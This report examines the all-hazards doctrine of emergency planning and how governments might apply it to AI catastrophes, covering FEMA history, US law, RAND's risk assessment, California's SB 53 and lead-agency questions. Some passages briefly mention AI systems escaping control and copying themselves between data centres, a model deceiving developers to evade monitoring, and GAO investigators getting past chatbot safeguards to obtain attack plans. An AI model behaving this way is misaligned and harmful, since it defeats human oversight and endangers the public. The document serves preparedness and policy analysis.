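# The all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness, applied to AI catastrophes

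## What the all-hazards approach is and how a plan is built under it

The all-hazards approach is a doctrine of emergency management, developed mainly in the United States, in which a government plans first for the tasks that most disasters have in common and then for what is specific to each hazard. Floods, earthquakes and chemical plant explosions have different causes, but after any of them somebody has to warn the public, shelter people who cannot go home, treat the injured and settle which agency is in charge. Planners can work out how to do these things once instead of starting again for every kind of disaster. American emergency managers have worked this way since about 1980. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress asked federal planners to consider global catastrophes as well, including those that might come from emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence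 (AI). No AI catastrophe has yet tested such planning, so the doctrine is best learned from the ordinary disasters that shaped it.

An all-hazards plan has a common core and a set of annexes, some of which deal with a single hazard in detail, although people often take the name to mean one plan for everything. Planners use risk assessment to decide how much to spend on each part of the work. Some people take the name to mean equal preparation for every hazard, which no government could afford. A Kansas county that follows the approach will consider hurricanes, see that they hardly ever reach it, and spend its money on tornadoes. *Principles of Emergency Management* (2007), a statement from the International Association of Emergency Managers (IAEM), requires managers to take account of "all hazards, all phases, all stakeholders and all impacts" and to set their priorities by risk. *Developing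 and Maintaining Emergency Operation Plans*, from ICMA, the association of city and county managers, likewise describes the federal planning guide as a guide to both "risk-informed planning" and "all-hazards, all-threats" plans.

### Origins

American emergency planning began as civil defence. In the 1950s and 1960s, the federal government wanted states and cities to prepare for nuclear attack. *A Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning*, published by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), traces some of its guidance to the Federal Civil Defense Guide of the 1960s. A series of severe natural disasters then drew attention away from nuclear attack. According to a FEMA training course, Congress created the position of federal coordinating officer in 1969 to represent the president in relief efforts, and in 1974 it set up the process by which presidents declare disasters.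 The Stafford Act of 1988, which amended the 1974 law, is still the main statute under which presidents declare disasters and release federal aid through FEMA.

Local planning was fragmented. One town might have a storm manual at the electricity company, separate procedures at the fire and police departments, a plan for the schools and another for cleanup, and these documents might hardly refer to one another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly* describes disaster response in those years as largely disorganised and reactive. The National Governors' Association studied the problem in 1978 and argued for "comprehensive emergency management", which treats all hazards, and all stages of a disaster, as one job. President Carter merged many of the federal offices into FEMA the following year. By the early 1980s managers had adopted what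 FEMA calls integrated emergency management, a single system for directing and coordinating the response whatever the cause.

The governors' scheme divided emergency management into four phases. Mitigation means reducing potential harm in advance, for instance by adopting building codes or moving houses off a flood plain. Preparedness covers plans, training and stockpiles. Response starts when the hazard strikes or is about to, and includes warning, rescue and emergency care. Recovery means rebuilding and restoring services, which can take years. The phases overlap. For example, a town that raises its houses as it rebuilds after a flood is doing both recovery and mitigation.

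After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, FEMA observed in its next strategic plan that the nation's attention had shifted from natural hazards to its ability to respond to future attacks. In 2003 the agency lost its independence and joined the new Department of Homeland Security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026), the department's founding law narrowed FEMA's mission and gave many of its functions to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It adds that Congress reversed many of these changes in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, after widespread criticism of the federal response to Hurricane Katrina. The 2006 act gave FEMA the mission of protecting the country from all hazards through a "risk-based" system, and FEMA (2008) adopted that mission, including mitigation and recovery, in its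 strategic plan.

### Building a plan

Planners use FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), better known as Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101 (CPG 101). This third version replaced one from 2010. A copy dated May 2025 also circulates, so planners should get the current text from FEMA's website. The guide's planning process has six steps.

The emergency manager first assembles a team from police, fire, public health, public works and the schools, and from outside organizations the plan will rely on, such as hospitals, utilities and charities. An agency that first learns of its duties during a disaster will not carry them out well. The team then assesses which hazards threaten the area, how likely each one is, which people and property are exposed, and what resources are available. This is the step where an all-hazards plan accounts for risk, and a hazard that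 ranks high enough later gets its own annex.

Next, the team sets goals and objectives. A goal is broad, such as getting people out of danger, while an objective is something planners can check in an exercise, such as emptying the low-lying districts before the wind makes the bridges unsafe. In the fourth step, the team works out how to meet its objectives. Planners lay a scenario out on a timeline, mark each point where somebody has to make a decision, and ask who acts, with what, and on what information. Shortages tend to show up at this step, often because two agencies are counting on the same buses.

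Planners write the document only after that. The base plan sets out authority, roles and coordination for every kind of disaster, including who may declare an emergency, who stands in for the mayor if nobody can reach her, which agency leads on what, how to spend money quickly and how to ask the state for help. Functional annexes follow, one for each task that many disasters require, such as public warning, evacuation, shelter or mass medical care. The hazard-specific annexes come last and should contain only what one hazard requires beyond these generic tasks. If the flood annex repeats the whole shelter procedure, someone will eventually revise one copy and forget the other.

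FEMA accepts other layouts. Many states arrange their annexes by Emergency Support Function, a federal scheme that groups agencies under numbered headings such as transportation and communications, so that state officials can find their federal counterparts. Whatever the layout, before a senior official signs the plan, the team checks that it covers the critical tasks, can be carried out with the jurisdiction's resources, has an acceptable cost, is complete, and complies with the law.

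Training and exercises are the final step. Most programmes start with a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through a scenario, and work up to full-scale drills with crews and vehicles in the field. After each exercise or real event, the team writes down what went wrong and changes the plan. FEMA has long advised reviewing every part of a plan at least once every two years.

Suppose a hurricane is heading for a coastal county. Under the base plan, the county executive may declare an emergency and order people to leave, and the emergency operations centre opens so that agencies can coordinate. Under the warning annex, staff send phone alerts and brief broadcasters. Under the evacuation and shelter annexes, buses collect people without cars and schools inland take them in. These parts of the plan also apply to other hazards. The hurricane annex adds maps of the districts that a storm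 surge would flood and a calculation of how many hours it would take to clear them by road. Counting back that many hours from the expected arrival of dangerous winds gives the latest safe time to order an evacuation.

If a rail tank car leaked chlorine in the same county a month later, she would use the same authority and the same alert system, and most of the shelter annex would still apply. But the people nearest the leak might need the opposite instruction, to stay indoors and shut the windows. If the plan had good generic annexes but no chemical annex, she could quickly send them the wrong instruction.

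In the field, responders work under the Incident Command System, which Californian fire agencies devised after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different departments struggled to work together. One incident commander sets the objectives, or several agencies set them jointly where their responsibilities overlap. Sections for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration report to the commander. Each supervisor oversees about five people, and the structure grows or shrinks with the incident. The job titles stay the same for every hazard, so a logistics chief from another state can take over the post without learning a new system.

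### Fifteen scenarios and a list of capabilities

A county can build its annexes from its own experience, but a national government preparing for things that have never happened needs another way to find out which tasks matter. After 2001, the United States tried to derive those tasks from imagined disasters. A presidential directive of December 2003 called for a national preparedness goal. To define that goal, the White House's Homeland Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, each a detailed story of one catastrophe with estimates of deaths, injuries and damage. Planners then catalogued what people would have to do in each story, which came to some 1,600 tasks. They picked out the critical ones and grouped them into capabilities, meaning things that a government must be able to do in a crisis. The resulting Target Capabilities List of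 September 2007 had 37 entries, each with its critical tasks, measures of performance and an estimate of the people and equipment needed.

The method is only as good as the scenarios it uses. Twelve of the fifteen were deliberate attacks: a nuclear bomb, a radiological device, four chemical attacks, anthrax, plague, contaminated food, foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, conventional bombs and a cyber attack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and pandemic influenza. None covered a wildfire, a river flood or a serious industrial accident.

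Drawing the list largely from attack scenarios affected some parts of it more than others. Four of the 37 capabilities concerned preventing attacks, including counter-terrorism investigation, and only three concerned recovery, which takes most of the time and money after a hurricane. The response capabilities were much less affected, because search and rescue, medical surge and mass care are much the same work whether a bomb or an earthquake brought the building down. The list therefore still served reasonably well for natural disasters. Its more serious weakness was that it left out any capability that none of the scenarios required. No scenario involved shutting off an AI system, and nothing on the list would have led a planner to prepare for that. FEMA replaced the list in 2011 with 31 broader "core capabilities", but the same problem faces anyone who attempts capability-based planning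 for AI, which means choosing what to prepare by asking what many scenarios require, without first ranking them by likelihood.

### The dispute in Washington

Since 2025 the Trump administration has been trying to move federal policy away from this doctrine. On 18 March 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. Section 3(b) gave the national security adviser 180 days to review policies on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and recommend changes, including a "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". Section 3(d) gave the adviser 240 days to review all national preparedness and response policies and recommend how to "move away from an all-hazards approach". These policies include Presidential Policy Directive 8, the basis of the present national preparedness system, and Homeland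 Security Presidential Directive 5, which made the Incident Command System standard across the country.

The order calls only for review and recommendations, so each of those directives stays in force until a president replaces it, and the statutes behind them stay in force until Congress changes them. Trump also ordered a National Resilience Strategy, due by 16 June 2025, and a National Risk Register, due by 13 November 2025. A planner should look for both before relying on the older directives. The Emergency Support Functions may also change. Trump listed them among "overlapping and overbroad" federal schemes and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes, which matters to any state that has arranged its annexes around them.

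The order defines neither "all-hazards" nor "risk-informed", and the difference is partly one of wording, since planners following the all-hazards doctrine are already supposed to set priorities by risk. The contrast does reflect a fair complaint that officials who say they are planning for everything can avoid saying what they will fund first. A register that puts numbers on risks would force them to choose. But those numbers are easiest to estimate for hazards with a long record of losses, such as floods. Any figure for an AI system escaping human control would be little better than a guess, and the risk could be overlooked if budgets are tied to the register, as the order intends. The register is also meant to cover "natural and malign" risks, a description that doesn't fit a catastrophe a developer causes by mistake.

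The president justified the change by saying that preparedness works best when states, local governments and even individuals take charge of it, with Washington in support. The FEMA Review Council, which he set up in January 2025, took up the same theme in its final report of 7 May 2026. According to The Washington Times (2026), the council found FEMA too quick to turn local disasters into national events, blamed mission creep and a growing bureaucracy in the capital, and said slow decisions were delaying states that wanted to rebuild. It still wanted some national body to help states when a disaster overwhelms them. KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026) counts ten recommendations and more than 150 actions, many of them about money. NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026) lists a single direct payment to survivors, block grants instead of reimbursement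 for public rebuilding, and a rule that FEMA pays only after other federal agencies have exhausted their programmes.

The council's report is advisory, and at least half of its recommendations need action by Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026). The council's members wanted the government to phase the changes in over two to three years. The administration has some support from government auditors, who have repeatedly found that FEMA may overestimate the need for federal relief, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But when FEMA earlier proposed to step back from smaller disasters, many emergency managers and local governments objected, and it withdrew or suspended the proposals. In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on FEMA Review Council Report* (2026), Bennie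 Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, similarly objected that the council's plan would weaken FEMA and push responsibilities onto states and towns without the money to meet them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FEMA Review Council Report, Like President Trump, Is Out of Touch* (2026) also criticizes the council for inviting public comment only a week before its final meeting.

Emily Gardner (2026) reports in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* that in late September 2026 FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum redefining emergency management, with immediate effect, as the "strategic coordination of emergency services" to protect lives and property and keep operations running. Under IAEM's 2007 definition, emergency management creates the framework within which communities "reduce vulnerability to hazards and cope with disasters".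 Hamilton's definition mentions neither reducing vulnerability nor recovery, though it doesn't limit which hazards count. It therefore narrows "all phases", whereas the executive order targets "all hazards". If FEMA applied the definition strictly, it would keep preparedness and response and drop much of the rest. But an administrator cannot amend a statute by memorandum. The 2006 law still makes mitigation and recovery part of FEMA's mission, and the Stafford Act still authorises the grants that pay for them.

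Hamilton had given his reasons in March 2025, during an earlier spell in charge, when he told FEMA's staff that the agency had become a "catch-all", taking on more and more work outside its authorities and original purpose. In October 2026 he told state officials to build up their reserves and capabilities so that they could handle most disasters without federal help, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026). David Richardson, one of his predecessors, thinks this is too timid. In *Last Chance* (2026), he describes a leaked plan to wind down routine disaster aid within six months and predicts that it will fail, because FEMA's headquarters keeps some 6,000 staff where he thinks 1,000 would do, and because states are used to turning to federal money first.

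Congress is considering a different reform, the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act, which would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security, expand several kinds of aid and delete "acts of terrorism" from the wording of FEMA's mission. A House committee approved the bill by 57 votes to 3 in September 2025, but it had not reached the House floor by July 2026, and in November the Democrats won control of Congress. In *Disasterology*, the disaster scholar Samantha Montano (2026) wants the new Congress to impeach Hamilton as unqualified. She also points out that the administration can get much of what it wants with little help from Congress, because federal help with recovery depends on presidential declarations, which a president can lawfully stop signing. Congress could respond by passing a separate relief bill for each disaster, which she calls "wildly inefficient", but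 it would still need FEMA to hand out the money.

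## How AI enters national catastrophe planning, and who would respond

Before any agency can plan for an AI catastrophe, the government has to put one on the list of risks it assesses and decide who would respond. Congress implicitly added AI to the US list in 2022, but it is much less clear who would take charge.

### The 2022 act

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorisation. The Act, which begins at section 821 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include nuclear war, abrupt climate change, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, and collisions with asteroids or comets. The list ends with "intentional or accidental threats" that come from developing or using "emerging technologies",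 which covers AI without naming it. The word "accidental" includes developers' mistakes, which the wording of the 2025 executive order leaves out.

The *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, an earlier Senate bill, would have created an interagency committee on these risks. Congress dropped the committee and gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA. The U.S. Code requires them to coordinate with officials from 16 named departments, agencies and White House offices. One of these officials is the under secretary of commerce for standards and technology, who heads the institute that houses the government's main AI-testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

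Congress required a report within a year and another every ten years. Each report has to estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, giving likelihood and consequences separately, and list even very unlikely threats. It also has to forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade and explain what stops the department from assessing it better. The second report is due in December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but too long for AI, because an assessment of AI will be out of date long before the next one is due.

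For an emergency planner, the more important requirement is an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together in a disaster. The annex must contain a strategy for providing people with food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation, health care and public safety. The U.S. Code requires its writers to assume that several layers of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are equally hard hit, and that the armed forces are in a conflict or otherwise unable to help much. This is hard to reconcile with the administration's policy of leaving most disasters to the states, because the annex is meant for disasters in which the states cannot respond adequately.

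The annex takes an almost purely all-hazards approach. It starts from a society without power or water, whatever the cause. It also applies to any "catastrophic incident", which can be a disaster that severely disrupts one area of the country, so planners can use it even when civilisation as a whole is not threatened. If an AI-driven cyber attack blacked out the Midwest, the strategy for feeding people would be as useful as after an earthquake. But Congress did not ask for the annex to cover how to stop such an attack.

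FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report on the results to Congress within a year of the exercise. Congress set no deadline for the annex, so the department can delay both the exercise and the report by not finishing it. The act also gives the secretary no new powers beyond coordinating the assessments and reports.

Only the assessment has clearly been delivered. RAND, a research organisation, published it after a September 2024 summit on carrying out the act, at least nine months after the report to Congress was due. *Reducing global risks*, by Founders Pledge, a charity whose members helped fund the group that held the summit, describes RAND's work as the basis for the department's own report. It is unclear whether the department has sent that report, and there is no public sign of the annex or the exercise.

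### RAND's assessment

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, studied six hazards for the department and FEMA: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. They reviewed unclassified literature, searching databases on 11 September 2023 for work published since 2013. Their main search found 88 papers on catastrophic risk from AI and 251 on extreme climate change. They compared the hazards by the deaths, ecosystem damage, social instability and loss of human capabilities they might cause, and judged how good the evidence was.

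They could give a frequency for some hazards, such as about once in 15,000 years for a supereruption and about once in 10 million years for the impact of an asteroid three kilometres across. For AI they offered no figure of their own and called the risk "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases where analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. They did report surveys, as evidence of what researchers believe. In one from 2022, the median estimate among 559 machine-learning researchers was a 5 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

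In their account, AI differs from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. It makes other dangers worse, either because someone misuses it or because it fails in ways people struggle to notice and correct. A decision-support system might wrongly tell a commander that enemy missiles are on the way. A program that designs molecules might help someone make a pathogen, although they would still have to produce it in a laboratory. Automated trading provided a small early example in 2012, when a fault in new software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day.

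Willis and colleagues were more dismissive of the idea that AI might take power from humans altogether. They found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years and described such scenarios as thought exercises. In support, they cite only an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are an illusion. Neither addresses whether people could keep control of a more capable system. The chapter is a 2024 assessment based mainly on a literature search from 2023, and it doesn't justify leaving loss of control out of a plan today.

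The assessment's treatment of response is a bigger problem for planners. It sorts possible measures under four headings: making the event less likely, interrupting the chain that leads to harm, reducing the severity of the effects, and improving response and recovery. For AI, the first two include safer development, human oversight, monitoring after release and keeping the ability to roll a system back. The assessment leaves the severity entry blank. It marks response and recovery "not applicable" because so many undefined pathways could lead to catastrophe that reviewing ways to recover seemed impractical.

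That reasoning is unsound because most pathways do not need their own recovery plan, which is why the all-hazards doctrine exists. A planner can prepare to run hospitals without electricity before knowing what will cut it off, and Congress had asked for this kind of preparation in the annex. Willis and colleagues come close to the same view in their concluding chapter, where they write that stronger government capacity, civil defence and social resilience would help against many of the six risks and possibly all of them. They also list stockpiles of food and medicine as a response to nuclear war, which would be just as useful if an AI error had started the war.

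The final chapter bases its risk management advice on how far a hazard's effects reach and how well people understand it. For well-understood hazards with regional effects, such as small asteroids or stronger hurricanes, governments should use their existing disaster plans. If the effects are global, as with a large asteroid, they also need international arrangements. For poorly understood hazards, including AI, the chapter recommends imagining many different scenarios, testing each strategy against all of them, and choosing one that works reasonably well across them. Planners should also run games and exercises, and expect to change course as they learn.

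This is good advice, and more useful than "not applicable". An accompanying recommendation weakens it by saying that governments should develop plans where "adequate evidence" supports the assessment. An official could quote that to put off planning for AI. Evidence about how an AI catastrophe would unfold may stay poor until one happens, but we already know a lot about what people need in a long blackout.

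### How classification decides what gets planned

The British government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a continuing pressure like antimicrobial resistance. It analyses chronic risks separately from the acute risks in its National Risk Register, and that analysis does not lead to emergency plans. Acute risks are events that could strike at a particular time and need an emergency response. For each one in the 2025 register, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and judge its likelihood over the next five years, or two years for a deliberate attack.

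The distinction between acute and chronic risks makes sense for much of what AI does, such as gradually changing the labour market or the supply of reliable news. But a department planning for an acute risk has a scenario with estimated casualties and damage, so it can check whether it has enough hospital beds or generators. It has no such scenario for a chronic risk. AI can still worsen an acute risk on the register, such as a cyber attack on infrastructure, and the plan for that attack would then apply.

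The short time horizon is also poorly suited to a hazard that may grow quickly after the period ends. The likelihood scale is too, because its lowest band covers everything below 0.2 per cent. An AI catastrophe with a one in a thousand chance would fall in the same band as one with a one in a million chance, although a planner should treat them very differently.

In a 2023 briefing, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council described AI as a process that amplifies other hazards, much as RAND's researchers do. Most AI disasters would probably reach emergency managers in a familiar form, such as an epidemic or a power failure. Health departments are responsible for epidemics and energy departments for power failures, but no department is responsible for an amplifier, so dealing with the AI system itself can be left unassigned.

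The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, also calls the risk systemic, meaning that harm comes from the way AI interacts with institutions and infrastructure. It divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and recommends work on all three, including incident reporting, crisis response, backup systems and extra staff the government can call on in a crisis. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lead or be responsible for much of the work on incident reporting and the security of powerful models. A government could do all this without settling whether AI is a chronic risk or an acute one.

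### What FEMA could do

In the United States, much depends on whether the president makes a declaration under the Stafford Act. The president can declare an "emergency" or a "major disaster", and a major disaster declaration allows more kinds of aid, including money for permanent rebuilding. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) traces how Congress narrowed the definition of a major disaster in 1988. Since then it has meant a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause", a fire, flood or explosion. An emergency is any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe.

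These definitions would split AI disasters in odd ways. If a faulty AI controller blew up a refinery, the explosion could qualify as a major disaster. If an AI-driven attack cut off power to three states in January, the president could declare an emergency, but the outage would not be a major disaster unless it led to something like a fire or a flood. A pandemic is harder to classify. All 50 states received major disaster declarations for COVID-19, which counted as a natural catastrophe, but government lawyers might hesitate to call a virus designed with AI natural.

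Even an emergency declaration is not automatic. President George H. W. Bush refused one for the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, and the mayor of Valdez told a House subcommittee that officials had turned the town down because the disaster was man-made. President Carter had taken a broader view under an earlier law, declaring emergencies for the buried chemical waste at Love Canal in 1978 and the arrival of Cuban refugees by boat in 1980.

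FEMA can still coordinate a response without a Stafford Act declaration. The president or the Secretary of Homeland Security can order it to help, or another agency can request its help and reimburse it. FEMA then supplies planners, logistics and a shared picture of events, but it cannot draw on the Act's aid programmes. The Congressional Research Service reports that FEMA did this eleven times in 2022 and 2023, and that in 2023 it was also assisting with 84 declared emergencies and major disasters. FEMA may cut back such support to protect its statutory duties, so an agency facing an AI incident in a bad hurricane season might get less help than it expected. Hamilton's memorandum of September 2026 would leave this role in place.

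### Which agency would lead

PPD-44, a 2016 presidential directive, covers incidents without a Stafford Act declaration. The president can name a lead federal agency, or the agencies involved can agree on one. The lead agency then appoints a senior official to set priorities, find gaps in the response and speak to the public. An older directive requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate federal resources in certain cases, such as when more than one federal agency has become substantially involved.

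In an AI incident, the choice of lead agency would probably depend on the kind of damage visible. The Department of Health and Human Services would be the natural leader in an epidemic. For a major cyber attack, PPD-41, a 2016 presidential directive, gives the FBI the lead in pursuing the attacker and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims protect their systems. Neither arrangement would fit well if an AI system were copying itself between data centres but had not yet hurt anyone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) might understand the system best, but it is a testing and standards office with no experience of running the response to a national emergency.

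Responders can lose days if they have to agree on a leader during the crisis. When someone mailed anthrax to the Senate in 2001, the federal response plan already had an annex on terrorism, but a study the following year found that responders were mostly unaware of how useful the plan could be. The Capitol Police ran the response for the first couple of days without an incident command structure, and their board eventually hired an outside consultant as incident commander. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the National Incident Commander, Admiral Thad Allen, complained that two sets of rules clashed: general disaster doctrine builds the response from the local level up, while the oil-spill plan puts federal officials in charge from the start. An AI incident could cause the same clash, because the damage would be local but one company in another state might control the means of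 stopping the system.

Preparations for the year 2000 went better. Officials feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail when the date changed, perhaps in many places at once. President Clinton set up a council in February 1998, nearly two years ahead, and FEMA chaired its working group on emergency services. FEMA wrote a Y2K supplement to the general federal response plan, worked with states on their own preparations, and planned exercises after a review of the 911 telephone system. It thus prepared for a technological hazard with a base plan and a hazard-specific annex. But Y2K planners knew in advance what the fault was and when it would occur, which planners for AI catastrophes do not.

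### Federal readiness since 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines the federal government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to three kinds of AI emergency. In the first, a powerful system becomes able to escape human control. In the second, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can then run it without the developer's safeguards. In the third, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. The scenarios are well chosen for finding out who is responsible, because the first begins inside a developer, the second with a spy and the third with the public.

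Federal policy has changed since Wasil and colleagues wrote. At the time, a 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so officials lost one way of learning about a dangerous system before it caused harm. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 did call for agencies to add AI incidents to their existing playbooks for cyber incidents. That would help most if a model's weights were stolen, since theft is a familiar kind of security breach, and least if a developer could no longer control its own system.

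### Incident reports in California

Under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The office must also give the public a way to report incidents, and it receives confidential summaries of the largest developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

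The definition leaves gaps. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer in the second of Wasil's scenarios could lawfully not tell the office while the thief was still preparing to use the model. Loss of control also counts only once it has killed or injured someone. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring even if no one has been hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

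The office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year. SB 53 does not let it order a developer to shut a model down. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but only afterwards. The reports could still help planners learn what AI incidents look like, and the office already knows how to call out the state's emergency services. But a report that arrives on the fifteenth day will be of little use in responding to a fast-moving incident.

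### China's four phases

China is bringing AI into an emergency system that already covers other hazards. The four phases of its general framework are prevention, warning, response and recovery. Its national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI safety among the risks authorities should watch. This lets officials include AI in emergency planning without first deciding whether it is a chronic risk, an acute risk or an amplifier of other risks.

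*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the gaps are mostly in the first two phases, prevention and warning, where concrete mechanisms for AI catastrophes are still under development. It suggests borrowing from the frontier safety policies of AI companies elsewhere. Under such a policy, a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it and commits in advance to stronger safeguards at each higher level of danger. A test result could then serve as the warning, as a high river gauge reading does for a flood, if the developer had to report it to the authorities.

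## Which tasks can be generic and which need a plan specific to AI

A government planning for AI catastrophes has to work out how much of its existing emergency plan would still apply. Planners can do this one task at a time, by asking whether the cause of the disaster changes what responders have to do. *A disaster by any other name* (Penta, Kendra and colleagues, 2021) uses the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli's distinction between demands that come from the hazard, such as washing chemicals off people after a leak, and demands that come from the response, such as finding staff, moving supplies and keeping agencies in touch with one another. Logistics and coordination change little from one disaster to the next, so a planner can usually leave them in the generic part of the plan.

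### The case for generic planning

Some researchers want governments to take the same approach to global catastrophes. Rumtin Sepasspour's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, criticises governments for dealing with one risk at a time and missing measures that would reduce several at once. A related article by Sepasspour, *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (2023), traces nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and advanced technologies to common drivers such as geopolitical competition and economic growth. Common drivers matter mostly for prevention. Shared remedies, such as food reserves, are more useful to emergency managers, who can do nothing about rivalry between great powers.

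Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas gave a further reason in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), arguing that researchers had concentrated on hazards and neglected vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that let a hazard do great harm. *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) similarly pairs hazards with the vulnerabilities that could turn them into global catastrophes, and singles out AI and climate change. Suppose every pharmacy and petrol station in a city depends on one payment network. An AI-driven attack, a solar storm or a botched software update could each leave people unable to buy medicine or fuel. The city can arrange for shops to take payment offline without knowing which of these will happen.

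Some evidence suggests that preparation for one kind of emergency carries over to others. *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012) used inspectors' ratings of 24 Israeli hospitals on 490 measures, of which 239 applied to every kind of emergency. Hospitals that were well prepared for mass casualties tended to be well prepared for chemical and biological emergencies too, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.55. Training and drills for each emergency were associated with better preparedness for all three. Equipment mostly did not carry over. Good equipment for chemical emergencies, for example, was associated with preparedness for those emergencies alone.

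These correlations are only moderate, and they don't show that preparing for one emergency improves readiness for another, since a well-run hospital may do everything better. The inspectors also measured readiness on paper and during visits, which may not predict how a hospital performs in a disaster. In *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, a commentary by two US health officials, Marcozzi and Lurie (2012) accepted the case for common capabilities but wanted a shorter list of validated measures. For someone planning for AI on a small budget, the hospital study modestly supports paying for exercises before specialised equipment.

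A recent American test examined a new way to plan an attack whose consequences would be familiar. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, prompted four of the most widely used chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a viable plan for an attack in less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards responded, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. The plans contained no new information, but the chatbots could assemble them within hours instead of the weeks or months the work would otherwise have taken.

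Ambulance crews and hospitals would treat victims of such an attack the same way as victims of any other, so they need no AI annex for it. But planners should perhaps expect more attacks, including several at once, and the police would have less time to notice the preparations. The earliest sign might be a series of refused requests that only the AI company can see. Somebody has to decide in advance when the company should call the police and which force to call. Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the investigation, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one of her first hearings will be on AI risks.

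### What COVID-19 says about specific plans

When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, Britain had a detailed plan for an influenza pandemic, written in 2011. The plan assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating patients and limiting disruption. It was meant to be adaptable to other diseases, such as SARS. But the stockpile of antiviral flu drugs didn't help against COVID-19, and the country had no system for testing people and tracing their contacts on the scale it needed. In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

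Critics of the all-hazards approach see COVID-19 as evidence for more specific planning. Peleg, Bodas and colleagues (2021), in *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning*, argue that a pandemic has little in common with other disasters and needs "an entirely different way of planning". They point to problems with early warning, the medical response, the choice of lead agency and political conflict. Countries also could not rely on help from abroad, because every country was in trouble at once. The same could happen in a fast-spreading AI catastrophe.

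Penta and colleagues defend the all-hazards approach by comparing the American response to COVID-19 with the response to other disasters. Agencies across the country used the Incident Command System, Los Angeles opened shelters, and the states received aid through ordinary disaster declarations. Penta and colleagues also quote a Canadian inquiry into SARS, which found that "there is no such thing as a pure public health emergency" because a serious epidemic soon affects schools, jails and the economy.

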